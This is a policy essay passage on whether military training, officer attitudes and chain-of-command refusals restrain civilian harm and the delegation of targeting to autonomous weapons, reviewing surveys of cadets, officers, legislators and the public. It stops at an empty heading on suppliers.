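If training in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, makes officers more careful, the effect should appear while they are still trainees. In *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, Bell (2024) surveyed 1,126 trainees at the beginning or end of three US Army programmes. Cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, spend four years in a military setting, with many hours on law and ethics. The Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months. All three programmes teach the same principles.

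Ratner describes the results for West Point and ROTC:

| Question | First-year cadets | West Point seniors | ROTC seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is killing a civilian justified to complete a mission? | Mostly no | More opposed | More opposed |
| Is killing a civilian justified to save a soldier? | Mostly yes | Mostly no | No change |
| Would you risk your unit to limit civilian deaths? | Ambivalent or unwilling | Much more willing | Little change |

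Part-time training strengthened cadets' existing opposition to killing civilians for the sake of a mission, but only West Point cadets came to put civilians ahead of fellow soldiers. Officer Candidate School likewise had little or no effect on trainees' willingness to risk their units to protect civilians. The public's concern for civilians is also weakest when protecting them would put soldiers at risk.

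The comparison is fairly strong. First-year cadets in the two programmes held similar views, so West Point did not simply attract gentler people. Civilian students' answers didn't change during university, so growing older doesn't explain the change among cadets. But Bell surveyed different people at the start and end of training, and cadets who disliked West Point's values may have left before the second survey. Seniors also know better than first-years what the Army wants to hear, and may have answered accordingly.

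The surveys also cannot show that the law itself made the difference. Bell uses "IHL training" to mean training in law, ethics and military rules together, and West Point cadets also live for four years among officers who reward some kinds of behaviour and punish others. A government that copied only the lectures might get the same results as ROTC.

Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions who were about to become officers. Those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection a higher priority than those who leaned Republican, and part of this gap remained after training. This composition effect could make an officer corps with a larger share of Republicans than the public less restrained than its training would suggest.

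A study in Israel also suggests that outlook matters. *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations* (Kimhi and Kasher, 2015) surveyed 122 regular combat soldiers, 120 combat reservists and 112 students on how much force they would use against a wanted terrorist in a house with other people inside. Heavy fire would protect the soldiers but endanger the other people in the house. Agreement with the proportionality principle was the best predictor of respondents' choices, and it accounted for the link between those choices and respondents' religious and political views. Teaching the principle might therefore encourage restraint, but people who already dislike using force may simply be more likely to agree with it.

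### Loyalty to the unit

Troops might become less careful with civilians because they have been in combat or because they feel bound to protect each other. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. New cadets, who had not seen combat, already thought it worse to kill a civilian to accomplish the mission than to protect a comrade. Most had barely started their training, so Army training can't fully explain this view. They may have arrived with the same preference for compatriots that the public shows.

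Military training can strengthen that loyalty. The United States teaches foreign armies both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) ran a survey experiment with Liberian soldiers on what they would do when these norms conflicted. The soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals first, especially those with more American training. Joyce did not assign the training at random, and the American instructors may have picked soldiers who were already loyal. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt that more training always means more restraint, because armies teach cohesion along with law.

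Combat exposure is harder to assess. Horowitz and Stam found that leaders who had seen combat were not especially likely to start disputes, but a person who has learned to dislike war might still call in an air strike when friends are under fire. Units in the most dangerous places have the most reason to shoot first. If their members care less about civilians, the cause may be anger, grief or an accurate view of the danger. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same soldiers before and after deployment and compare units that faced similar threats.

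### From answers to conduct

To see whether the effect of training carried over into war, Bell asked US Army veterans about their time in Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that unit leaders from West Point enforced the law of war more than leaders from the other programmes did. These leaders were no stricter about other rules, so general discipline alone does not explain the difference. West Point leaders also seemed to emphasise ethics and civilian protection more, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

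The veterans who remembered a leader stressing the protection of civilians were much more likely to report that their unit had made it a priority. Bell found that the link held after he accounted for factors such as discipline, enemy threat and time under fire. This is weaker evidence about behaviour than he takes it to be, because the same person described both the leader and the unit, in nearly the same words, and veterans who are proud of their service may rate both highly. Records of civilian deaths, matched to where each unit's officers had trained, would be a much better test.

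The war in Afghanistan offers some evidence about senior commanders. An article in War on the Rocks credits reforms under Generals McChrystal, Petraeus, Allen and Dunford with reducing the civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force by 69% by 2012. Its author, who helped draw up the recommended reforms, attributes the fall to leadership, training and better use of data, and believes the changes also helped the mission and protected the troops. If so, the trilemma is less rigid than it looks, because a better-run force can spare civilians without putting its soldiers in more danger. But the author has a stake in the reforms' success, and the war changed in other ways over those years.

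The generals got this result without needing to change their soldiers' opinions. Front-line troops may have minutes or seconds to decide whether to call for an air strike, but senior officers decide beforehand when strikes are available and who must approve them. They can also loosen those rules. Dill and Schubiger mention that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan were later relaxed, and that civilian casualties rose steeply in some of the places where American forces were fighting.

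Commanders in Afghanistan also had a military reason to spare civilians. *Inconstant Care* cites research on similar wars in which local people responded to civilian deaths by giving more support to insurgents. The commanders' restraint therefore doesn't show that they valued civilians' lives more than the public did. They would have less of this incentive in a war between large conventional armies, where the enemy doesn't depend on the goodwill of villagers.

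## Handing targeting to autonomous weapons

Most people say they oppose weapons that choose their own targets, but many change their minds if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a human pilot or if other countries are building it. In a 2013 American survey that asked soldiers and civilians the same question, soldiers objected more strongly. Later studies of the armed forces mostly measure how much officers trust AI, which is a poor guide to whether they would refuse to use it. There is less evidence on legislators' views of autonomous weapons than on their views of nuclear weapons.

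### Opposition in general polls

The polling firm Ipsos has asked about these weapons several times for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban them. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) covers 20,505 adults in 28 countries. On average, 61% opposed using such weapons, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. Opposition was 56% in 2017 and 61% in 2018. Support varied widely by country in 2018, reaching 50% in India and 41% in Israel (Ipsos, 2019).

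In Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), 66% of opponents agreed that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures. Opponents could give more than one reason.

The question, quoted in Human Rights Watch (2021), described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing their legal and moral implications. It left out what the weapons would attack and what an army would use instead, so a pacifist who dislikes all new weapons and a retired pilot who trusts only other pilots would give the same answer.

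Charli Carpenter, whose Human Security Lab later ran the survey on nuclear law, asked Americans a similar question in 2013, and about 55% were opposed. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reports that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the families of active-duty troops were more supportive than the troops themselves. Relatives may think first about keeping the soldier safe, while the soldier may also think about working next to the machine.

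Both groups answered the same question, so the gap reflects a real difference in attitude, with the military-trained group more restrained. But active-duty troops make up only about one in 200 American adults, so unless Carpenter recruited extra ones, the most striking result comes from a handful of respondents. Few of them would have been elites. The survey is also more than a decade old, and troops have since seen far more of what drones and software can do.

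### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question in an experiment but gave some respondents a military context. Opposition fell substantially when autonomous weapons were described as more useful than the alternatives. Support also rose when the weapons would protect soldiers and when other countries were competing to get them. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) accepts that Carpenter found widespread opposition but argues that it depends on the context.

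Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) criticised the experiment. The title refers to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war against weapons that offend the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons do so. Whether they are right depends partly on whether conscience means people's first reaction or their judgement after hearing the weapon's advantages. Horowitz's approach is better for predicting what voters would accept in a war, because a government that wanted the weapons would make sure voters heard about the advantages.

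For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between two drones. In the scenario, a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria has found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send either a drone whose pilot chooses what to hit or one whose software does. Some respondents read nothing about errors, some read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and others read that the piloted drone was more likely to. The 7% in the table is the published figure, and the other figures are estimates based on the published odds ratios.

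| Risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 60% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 65% |

Support for the autonomous drone rose from a small minority to a majority when respondents read that it was modestly more accurate. Rosendorf and his co-authors also asked 300 other Americans to guess the risks, and the average guess was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many people who reject the autonomous drone evidently assume that it will kill more civilians. When explaining their choice in their own words, respondents who had read nothing about errors mostly said that a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters.

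Mistaken beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain the preference for human pilots, because most people still preferred the pilot when the risks were equal. That preference may be slight, since people who leaned faintly towards human pilots had to give the same answer as people who find the machine abhorrent. The last two rows of the table are better evidence of a deeper objection, because few additional people chose the autonomous drone when its advantage was much larger, and the difference between those rows could be due to chance. About a third of respondents seem to prefer a human pilot even if considerably more civilians would die.

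Accountability mattered less to respondents than legal scholars might expect. Telling one group that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

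Philosophers distinguish contingent objections, which depend on the current state of the technology, from non-contingent ones, which would apply even to a perfect machine. The Ipsos respondents mostly endorsed a non-contingent objection when they saw it on a list. The Americans in the drone experiment mostly raised a contingent one, and most of them gave it up when the facts changed. *Mind over Metal* reports a later experiment by the same team (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and support was highest in China.

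People who choose the more accurate drone may be just as restrained as before. The experiment forced them to choose between protecting civilians and keeping human control, and they may care more about civilians. In a real war, however, the claim that software makes fewer mistakes would come from the government that wanted to use it, and few voters could check whether it was true.

### Rivals, research and treaties

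Americans' support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on what else the question mentions. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe a recent Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in war and 48% were opposed. When the question supposed that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios named China in its headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), although the question referred only to other nations.

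In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents had read briefings and arguments on both sides. Support had been 81% a year earlier, and it differed little between the parties. As with nuclear disarmament, people can consistently support a worldwide ban and still want American weapons if others build them first. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 27% of Americans hold both views.

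A third poll, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), asked 1,976 adults in February about AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them and 13% opposed even research. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to deploy them (35% against 16%). The Gallup poll didn't offer a research-only option, which some of its 39% would probably have chosen. If a government called its programme research, the public would therefore have little reason to object until the weapons were ready.

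In the same poll, 79% said that a human being should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with almost no difference between the two parties. Rocco's *New Poll* reports a similar figure from a poll for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement. People tend to agree with statements like these, which mention no drawbacks. A decision-support system also meets the requirement that a human make the final decision, at least formally.

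The public does seem to find that arrangement easier to accept. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany and Taiwan. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from "not at all appropriate" (1) to "completely appropriate" (7). Three of the uses involved lethal force:

- identifying potential targets for future air strikes
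- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention

Support fell with each step down this list, and the last use was the least popular of the six in every country. But its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. These results seem far more permissive than those from Ipsos. One reason may be that Jungherr and colleagues described the machine as a defence system, which sounds less threatening than a weapon that searches for targets. They acknowledge that an offensive system would probably have met more principled opposition.

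The survey also measured how strongly people believe that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. This belief was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses (a standardised coefficient of −0.02). It did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system (−0.17), but the belief that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly (0.74). Hawkish people supported military AI more in general. So did people who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they think something so powerful is dangerous to leave to the enemy. The survey can't show which belief causes which, but it suggests that the public would resist the use of AI in war less in a country where people find AI useful at work and at home.

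### Officers' trust in AI

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Both colleges teach experienced officers, and the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from among their students, as Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* points out. These officers are the closest to elites of any military group in this section.

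In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers the technology saved and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

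Officers' average trust was 0.59 for moderately precise AI, 0.62 for substantially precise AI and 0.70 for the most precise. It was 0.68 when the AI collected intelligence, about 0.07 higher than when it carried out strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it. Trust was also higher when there were fewer civilian deaths, more soldiers were saved or the AI contributed more to the mission.

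These effects are modest. The difference between moderate and maximum precision is less than half a point on the original five-point scale, and officers leaned towards trusting even the less attractive versions. Lushenko defines trust as willingness to use a technology because one expects it to work reliably. An officer could trust a weapon in this sense and still think it wrong to use, or distrust it and use it under orders. If officers hold back mainly because they do not trust the weapons, better engineering would remove that restraint.

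International rules may affect officers' views of AI more than the public's, since Lushenko cites earlier research in which different kinds of regulation did not change public support for AI. This comparison is tentative because his study measured trust and the earlier research measured support. UN approval for a war likewise affected the views of foreign policy elites more than those of the public. As one reason for his prediction, Lushenko suggests that officers may like international rules because they spread the blame when something goes wrong.

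Other military samples show a similar mix of interest and caution. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed future American officers for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), partly to test the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Cadets trusted it in principle but were conservative about how the military should use and oversee it. They also distinguished battlefield AI from AI that advises commanders. In a British study that Lushenko cites, senior officers at a staff college weighed much the same factors as his own respondents.

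Lushenko reports that Macdonald and Schneider (2019) found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Because human pilots fly those drones remotely, the soldiers apparently wanted someone overhead who shared some of the risk or could see the fight directly, rather than objecting to software. If so, troops might resist an autonomous aircraft even more in an emergency, when a commander would also be most tempted to send whatever could arrive first.

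### Whether a person would catch the mistake

Keeping a person in charge of each strike protects civilians only if that person notices when the software is wrong. People can die when operators rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias, or reject it without good reason, which they call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

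In 2022, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way. The advice was sometimes wrong. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI tended to over-rely on it, while those who knew more were better at judging when to accept its advice.

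Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Similar public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

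Cadets changed their answers less often than the public and paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. A summary table in the paper also shows cadets switching less often, though its overall rates are higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm made little difference to either group. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed the algorithm's wrong advice in 9% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets were less prone to this error. They attribute the difference to cadets' military education and experience with AI, but say they can't prove it.

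The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. With only two possible answers, the public's 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have more reason to take anyone's advice than cadets who can recognise the aircraft. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at the task. That would still be good news about trained officers, but only for decisions they can check themselves. An officer reviewing a list of buildings that software has compiled from phone records and satellite images may be guessing, much as the public was with the aircraft.

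The cadets also all attended one American college and were mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The surveys were three years apart, and in that time chatbots made AI familiar to many more people. In the full sample of 9,000, the public did respond to how well tested the adviser was, so the apparent gap in responses may partly reflect the smaller sample of young people.

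Cadets were more likely than the young public to say that AI has many beneficial uses, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Officers and the public may both come to trust better software, but the person who approves each strike would then be less likely to notice its remaining mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

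### Legislators and other elites

For *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public on a related subject, automated nuclear launch. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO attacks its forces there. In one version, President Vladimir Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, he has handed the decision to a computer that will launch automatically. Two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people, each read one version, and 117 members of parliament read both.

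The first public sample thought Russia was 12 points more likely to carry out its threat if a computer was in charge, and 13 points more likely to launch a nuclear weapon by accident. Members of parliament saw no significant difference on either question. They put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% in both versions. They were still about 9 points less willing to support a NATO attack when a computer controlled the weapons.

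Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. If so, legislators have one less reason to object to automation in their own armed forces. But the question was about an enemy's nuclear weapons, and politicians might be more sceptical of a contractor seeking funding from them. The designs also differed. The members of parliament saw both versions, so some may have tried to give consistent answers, which would have hidden an effect.

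Evidence on other elites is scattered. Lushenko cites research in which citizens and security analysts had a similar preference for non-lethal uses of AI. *Algorithmic Aversion?* mentions surveys in which AI researchers and American local officials also seemed averse to autonomous weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts, a large majority of whom thought that new technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

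The main results are hard to combine because so few of them come from matched questions.

| Groups | Question | Year | Result | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in 28 countries | Use of autonomous weapons | 2020–21 | 61% opposed | No elite sample |
| US adults | Develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons | 2026 | 21% in favour | No elite sample |
| US adults | Prefer the autonomous drone | 2022 | 7%, or about 60% if it is somewhat more accurate | No elite sample |
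| US war college officers | Trust in AI | 2023 | 0.59 to 0.70, depending on precision | No public sample |
| US military-trained sample and public | Autonomous weapons in general | 2013 | Military-trained more opposed | Yes |
| West Point cadets and young public | Accepting advice on aircraft | 2025 and 2022 | Cadets changed their answers less often | Same task, different years |
| British parliamentarians and public | Effect of automating a nuclear threat | 2023–24 | Only the public feared more accidents | Same scenario, different designs |

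None of the matched comparisons tests the main question here, whether senior officers or legislators would be less willing than citizens to let software choose targets when it offers a clear military advantage. The 2013 survey did not ask respondents to consider such an advantage, and the other two comparisons measured something else.

### Why nuclear restraint may not carry over

The officers and strategists in Logan's survey were clearly more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, but this finding may not hold for autonomous weapons. The two kinds of weapon differ in ways that could weaken elite restraint or even make elites less restrained than the public.

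Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a president who ordered a strike would openly break that record. Autonomous weapons have no similar history of non-use. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it, already selects its target without human input after launch. An army can also move towards full autonomy gradually. Software might first suggest targets, then rank them, then fire unless an officer objects within a minute. Jungherr and colleagues found that support declines along such a sequence, but an officer or legislator compares each step only with the previous one, so refusing may never seem clearly necessary.

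The scale of harm differs too. A nuclear strike on a city kills so many civilians that no commander can overlook the harm, so concern for civilians makes officers reluctant to use the weapon. The same concern can make them more willing to use autonomous weapons, because governments and manufacturers present the technology as faster and more precise than people. The officers most troubled by a nuclear strike might be the first to accept software that was expected to spare civilians. Such software would also appeal to officers who put their own troops first, because it keeps those troops out of danger.

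Worries about what other countries will do also affect support for nuclear and autonomous weapons in opposite ways. Fear of setting a precedent lowered Americans' support for nuclear use, while in the Gallup poll the idea that other nations had already developed autonomous weapons raised support for building them. Restraint protects a country only while its rivals are also restrained, and people find it easier to believe that rivals are restrained with nuclear weapons. The officers in Lushenko's study may be less swayed by this argument than the public. He had predicted that they would trust AI more if adversaries were using it, but adversaries' use was not among the factors he found to matter.

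Logan thinks knowledge explains much of the nuclear gap, but it may not have the same effect here either. Nuclear war looks worse the more someone learns about it, but learning about AI seems to make people more aware of both its uses and its faults, as it may have done for the West Point cadets. An officer who uses good software every day could easily come to trust it more than a voter who has only seen it in films does.

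Elites have one motive for resisting autonomous weapons that has no close nuclear equivalent. Lushenko notes that armed forces tend to be conservative about new technologies that threaten their existing cultures and missions. Software that selects targets takes over work that officers regard as their own. Their resistance might protect civilians, but it would come from professional pride as much as principle, and a government could weaken it by giving officers a senior role in running the new system.

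The two kinds of restraint coincide when the machine controls nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep those weapons under human control, but Russia has not. The four countries' promises about conventional weapons are much vaguer, even though software is far more likely to select a truck or an apartment block as a target than a city.

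## Who in the chain of command could resist delegation

Someone who disapproves of handing targeting to software can resist it only if their job lets them block or delay the plan, and only if they refuse before someone else can take over. In the United States, where most of the survey evidence comes from, the power to block delegation varies greatly by position.

| Position | What they can block | How fast |
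|---|---|---|
| Political leader | The whole policy | At once |
| Legislature | Money and legal authority | Months or years |
| Senior commander | Use of the software in one campaign | Hours or days |
| Military lawyer | Nothing directly, though commanders may heed an objection | Minutes for a strike, months for a new weapon |
| Operator | One strike, or one shift's strikes | Seconds or minutes |
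| Supplier | Its own product | As fast as the contract and the technology allow |
| Voters | The government's hold on office | Years |

### Leaders and legislators

A president could order the military to keep people in charge of targeting, and could withdraw that order just as easily. American policy on human judgement in autonomous weapons has rested mainly on a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

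Surveys of elites rarely reach heads of government, so researchers mostly have to infer their willingness to delegate. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that leaders may be reluctant to automate a nuclear launch because they would lose personal control and risk escalation. The first reason hardly applies to conventional targeting, because a president who never chose which trucks to bomb loses no personal control when software replaces the captain who did.

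Apart from any gain in speed or accuracy, a leader might even want to remove the people who could refuse, to make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated nuclear threat is more credible because a computer would carry it out even though doing so would be ruinous. In their first British public sample, 20% strongly opposed attacking Russian forces when a computer controlled Russia's response, compared with 10.9% when Putin did.

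A legislature can forbid a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but it may prefer not to vote. Lewis (2025), in *Interdependence*, summarises Patrick Hulme's *War and Responsibility*, which argues that fear of blame shapes how American politicians use war powers. In Hulme's model, presidents risk a full-scale war only when Congress has formally authorised it, because lawmakers then share responsibility for a defeat. Presidents often begin smaller interventions without authorisation, which suits lawmakers who favour the intervention but don't want to endorse it formally. Hulme analysed tens of thousands of congressional speeches and found that presidents who acted without authorisation almost always had lawmakers' support.

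Lawmakers face a similar problem with targeting software. If they vote to allow it, they share the blame when it hits a hospital, and if they vote to ban it, opponents will blame them for soldiers' deaths. Most would probably rather leave the decision to the Defense Department.

Hulme nevertheless concludes that legislators have more influence over war than people commonly think. If presidents need a formal vote before a large war, lawmakers have the most bargaining power just before it starts, when they could make human approval of targets a condition of their support. After the first casualties, anyone who proposed withdrawing a system already in use would be accused of endangering the troops.

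### Commanders and their lawyers

A senior commander can require an officer to examine every target, and the rule can take effect within hours. Commanders can also resist without openly refusing. They can ask for more tests, restrict the software to radar sites and empty runways, or require approval from someone so senior that hardly anyone uses it. The generals who reduced civilian deaths in Afghanistan also worked through rules and procedures. But a political leader who notices can overrule or replace the commander.

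A commander who openly objects to an order may only get it changed rather than withdrawn. In 2017, General John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, described how he would respond to an illegal order from a president. He would say it was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and they would work out other options. A commander who objected to autonomous targeting might reach a similar compromise, such as giving an officer thirty seconds to cancel each strike.

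The surveys suggest that commanders would be more likely to object to an unreliable system than to delegation itself. Logan's officers and strategists were more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, but the war-college students in Lushenko's study leaned towards trusting AI, even less precise versions of it.

Military lawyers advise commanders, who can usually overrule them. They review new weapons before use and, in many operations, assess individual targets. Autonomous targeting shifts more of the legal judgment to the weapon review, because a lawyer who approves the software also approves targets that nobody has yet seen. Experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths are excessive, so a lawyer can seldom cite a figure to show that the software allows too many.

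Lawyers who object also depend on superiors who are willing to listen. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to a president's orders. Their successors may be just as independent, but they know why he dismissed their predecessors.

### What troops say they would refuse

An operator can stop a strike in seconds. The best-known case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer wrongly reported an incoming American nuclear attack. Petrov decided it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors, who might have ordered retaliation. His position allowed him to act on his doubts about the computer's report without refusing an order, and he may have had no moral objection to retaliating against a real attack.

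In June 2025, the Human Security Lab asked 750 American veterans and active-duty personnel to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a city. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse and 14% gave another answer. Some in the last group said it would depend on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons first or whether they trusted the president's motives. Respondents also wrote that they would ask for clarification, protest to their superiors, resign or desert.

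Complying and refusing were about equally common, given the margin of error of 4.3 points. A year earlier, 83% of the lab's military-trained sample said that a nuclear strike on an area where civilians live should never be legal. If the two samples hold similar views, at least 27% of such people would obey an order that they think the law should forbid. More people therefore disapprove of an act in a survey than would refuse to carry it out, even when the act is destroying a city.

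The June survey ran from 9 to 23 June, while Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. Support for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons fell by 10 points over those two weeks. Across the whole period, 32% wanted the president to keep that authority, 47% would allow nuclear use only in limited and extreme circumstances, and 21% would never allow it. Among those who wanted limits, 44% would require someone besides the president to authorise a launch.

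The 10-point fall is weak evidence for Carpenter's view, quoted by UMass Amherst, that the nuclear taboo may be strengthening. The lab compared three phases of the survey, and if each had about 250 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between two phases would be about 10 points. The people who answered after the American strikes may also have differed from those who answered before. Even if the fall is real, it may reflect distrust of one person's judgement in a crisis more than a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons.

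In a second poll, the lab asked 818 active-duty troops about unlawful orders more generally. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80% understood that they have a duty to disobey orders that violate the Constitution, human rights or humanitarian law. Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025) adds that just over 40% gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey. Unprompted, 26% mentioned harming civilians, and another 15% cited other examples, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops.

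These unprompted answers are better evidence than agreement with a ready-made statement, but most respondents gave no specific example. *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, by the lab's researchers in Air Force Times, explains that the military conditions troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuances, although they can be prosecuted for obeying a "manifestly unlawful" order. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey.

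Targeting software is an even less clear case. An order to torture a prisoner has a visible victim and breaks a rule every soldier knows. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the order to start using one might come as a software update with a training course. A technician who would never fire on a family might install a program that does so weeks later. Both polls therefore probably overstate how many troops would refuse to take part in delegation.

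### How many refusals it would take

Even a modest willingness to refuse can be a strong safeguard if an order requires several people to cooperate. If it requires n people, none of whom can be replaced, and each refuses independently with probability p, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.42, the share who said they would refuse the nuclear order, that chance is 42% for one person, 66% for two and about 93% for five.

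Real chains of command are weaker than this because people in them hear the same briefings and worry about the same enemy, so their decisions are not independent. If in half of all crises the government convinces everyone that the order is necessary, and in the rest it convinces hardly anyone, each person might refuse with probability 0.02 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. The average is still 0.42, but the chance of at least one refusal among five people falls to (0.096 + 0.9998)/2, or about 55%. It falls because most refusals occur in the same crises, where one would have been enough.

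Most staff are also replaceable. Suppose a commander can try k people for each of n posts, and each person independently refuses with probability p. A post then stays empty with probability p^k, and the chance that at least one empty post stops the order is 1 − (1 − p^k)^n. With five posts and three candidates for each, that chance is only 32%.

Shared views help the objectors in this case. If each of the five posts has three candidates, and the mood varies between crises as before, the chance of stopping the order rises from 32% to 49%. A commander can easily replace one dissenter, but not a whole unit that agrees with them. When staff are replaceable, a common professional standard may therefore protect civilians better than a few unusually brave individuals.

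Automation reduces the number of posts, and with it the number of people who can refuse.

| Hypothetical chain of command (p averages 0.42) | Chance that refusal stops the order |
|---|---|
| Five irreplaceable people, independent | 93% |
| Five irreplaceable people, shared views | 55% |
| Five posts, three candidates each, independent | 32% |
| Five posts, three candidates each, shared views | 49% |
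| One irreplaceable person | 42% |
| One post, three candidates, independent | 7% |
| No human posts | 0% |

The 42% comes from a question about a nuclear attack on a city, and many of the respondents were veterans who no longer have to obey orders, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how officers would react to targeting software. If only 5% of officers would refuse to switch the software on, and the order depended on five who could not be replaced, there would be a 23% chance that at least one refused. With three candidates for each post, refusals would stop the order only if all three candidates for the same post refused, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,600.

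Legislators could make it harder to work around an officer's refusal. A law might require two named officers to approve each use of an autonomous weapon, and forbid their superiors from replacing an officer who refuses until an outside body has reviewed the case. Officers would then be harder to replace, more like the irreplaceable people in the first row of the table. The law would also cause delays, and in some emergencies people would die as a result.

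### Suppliers

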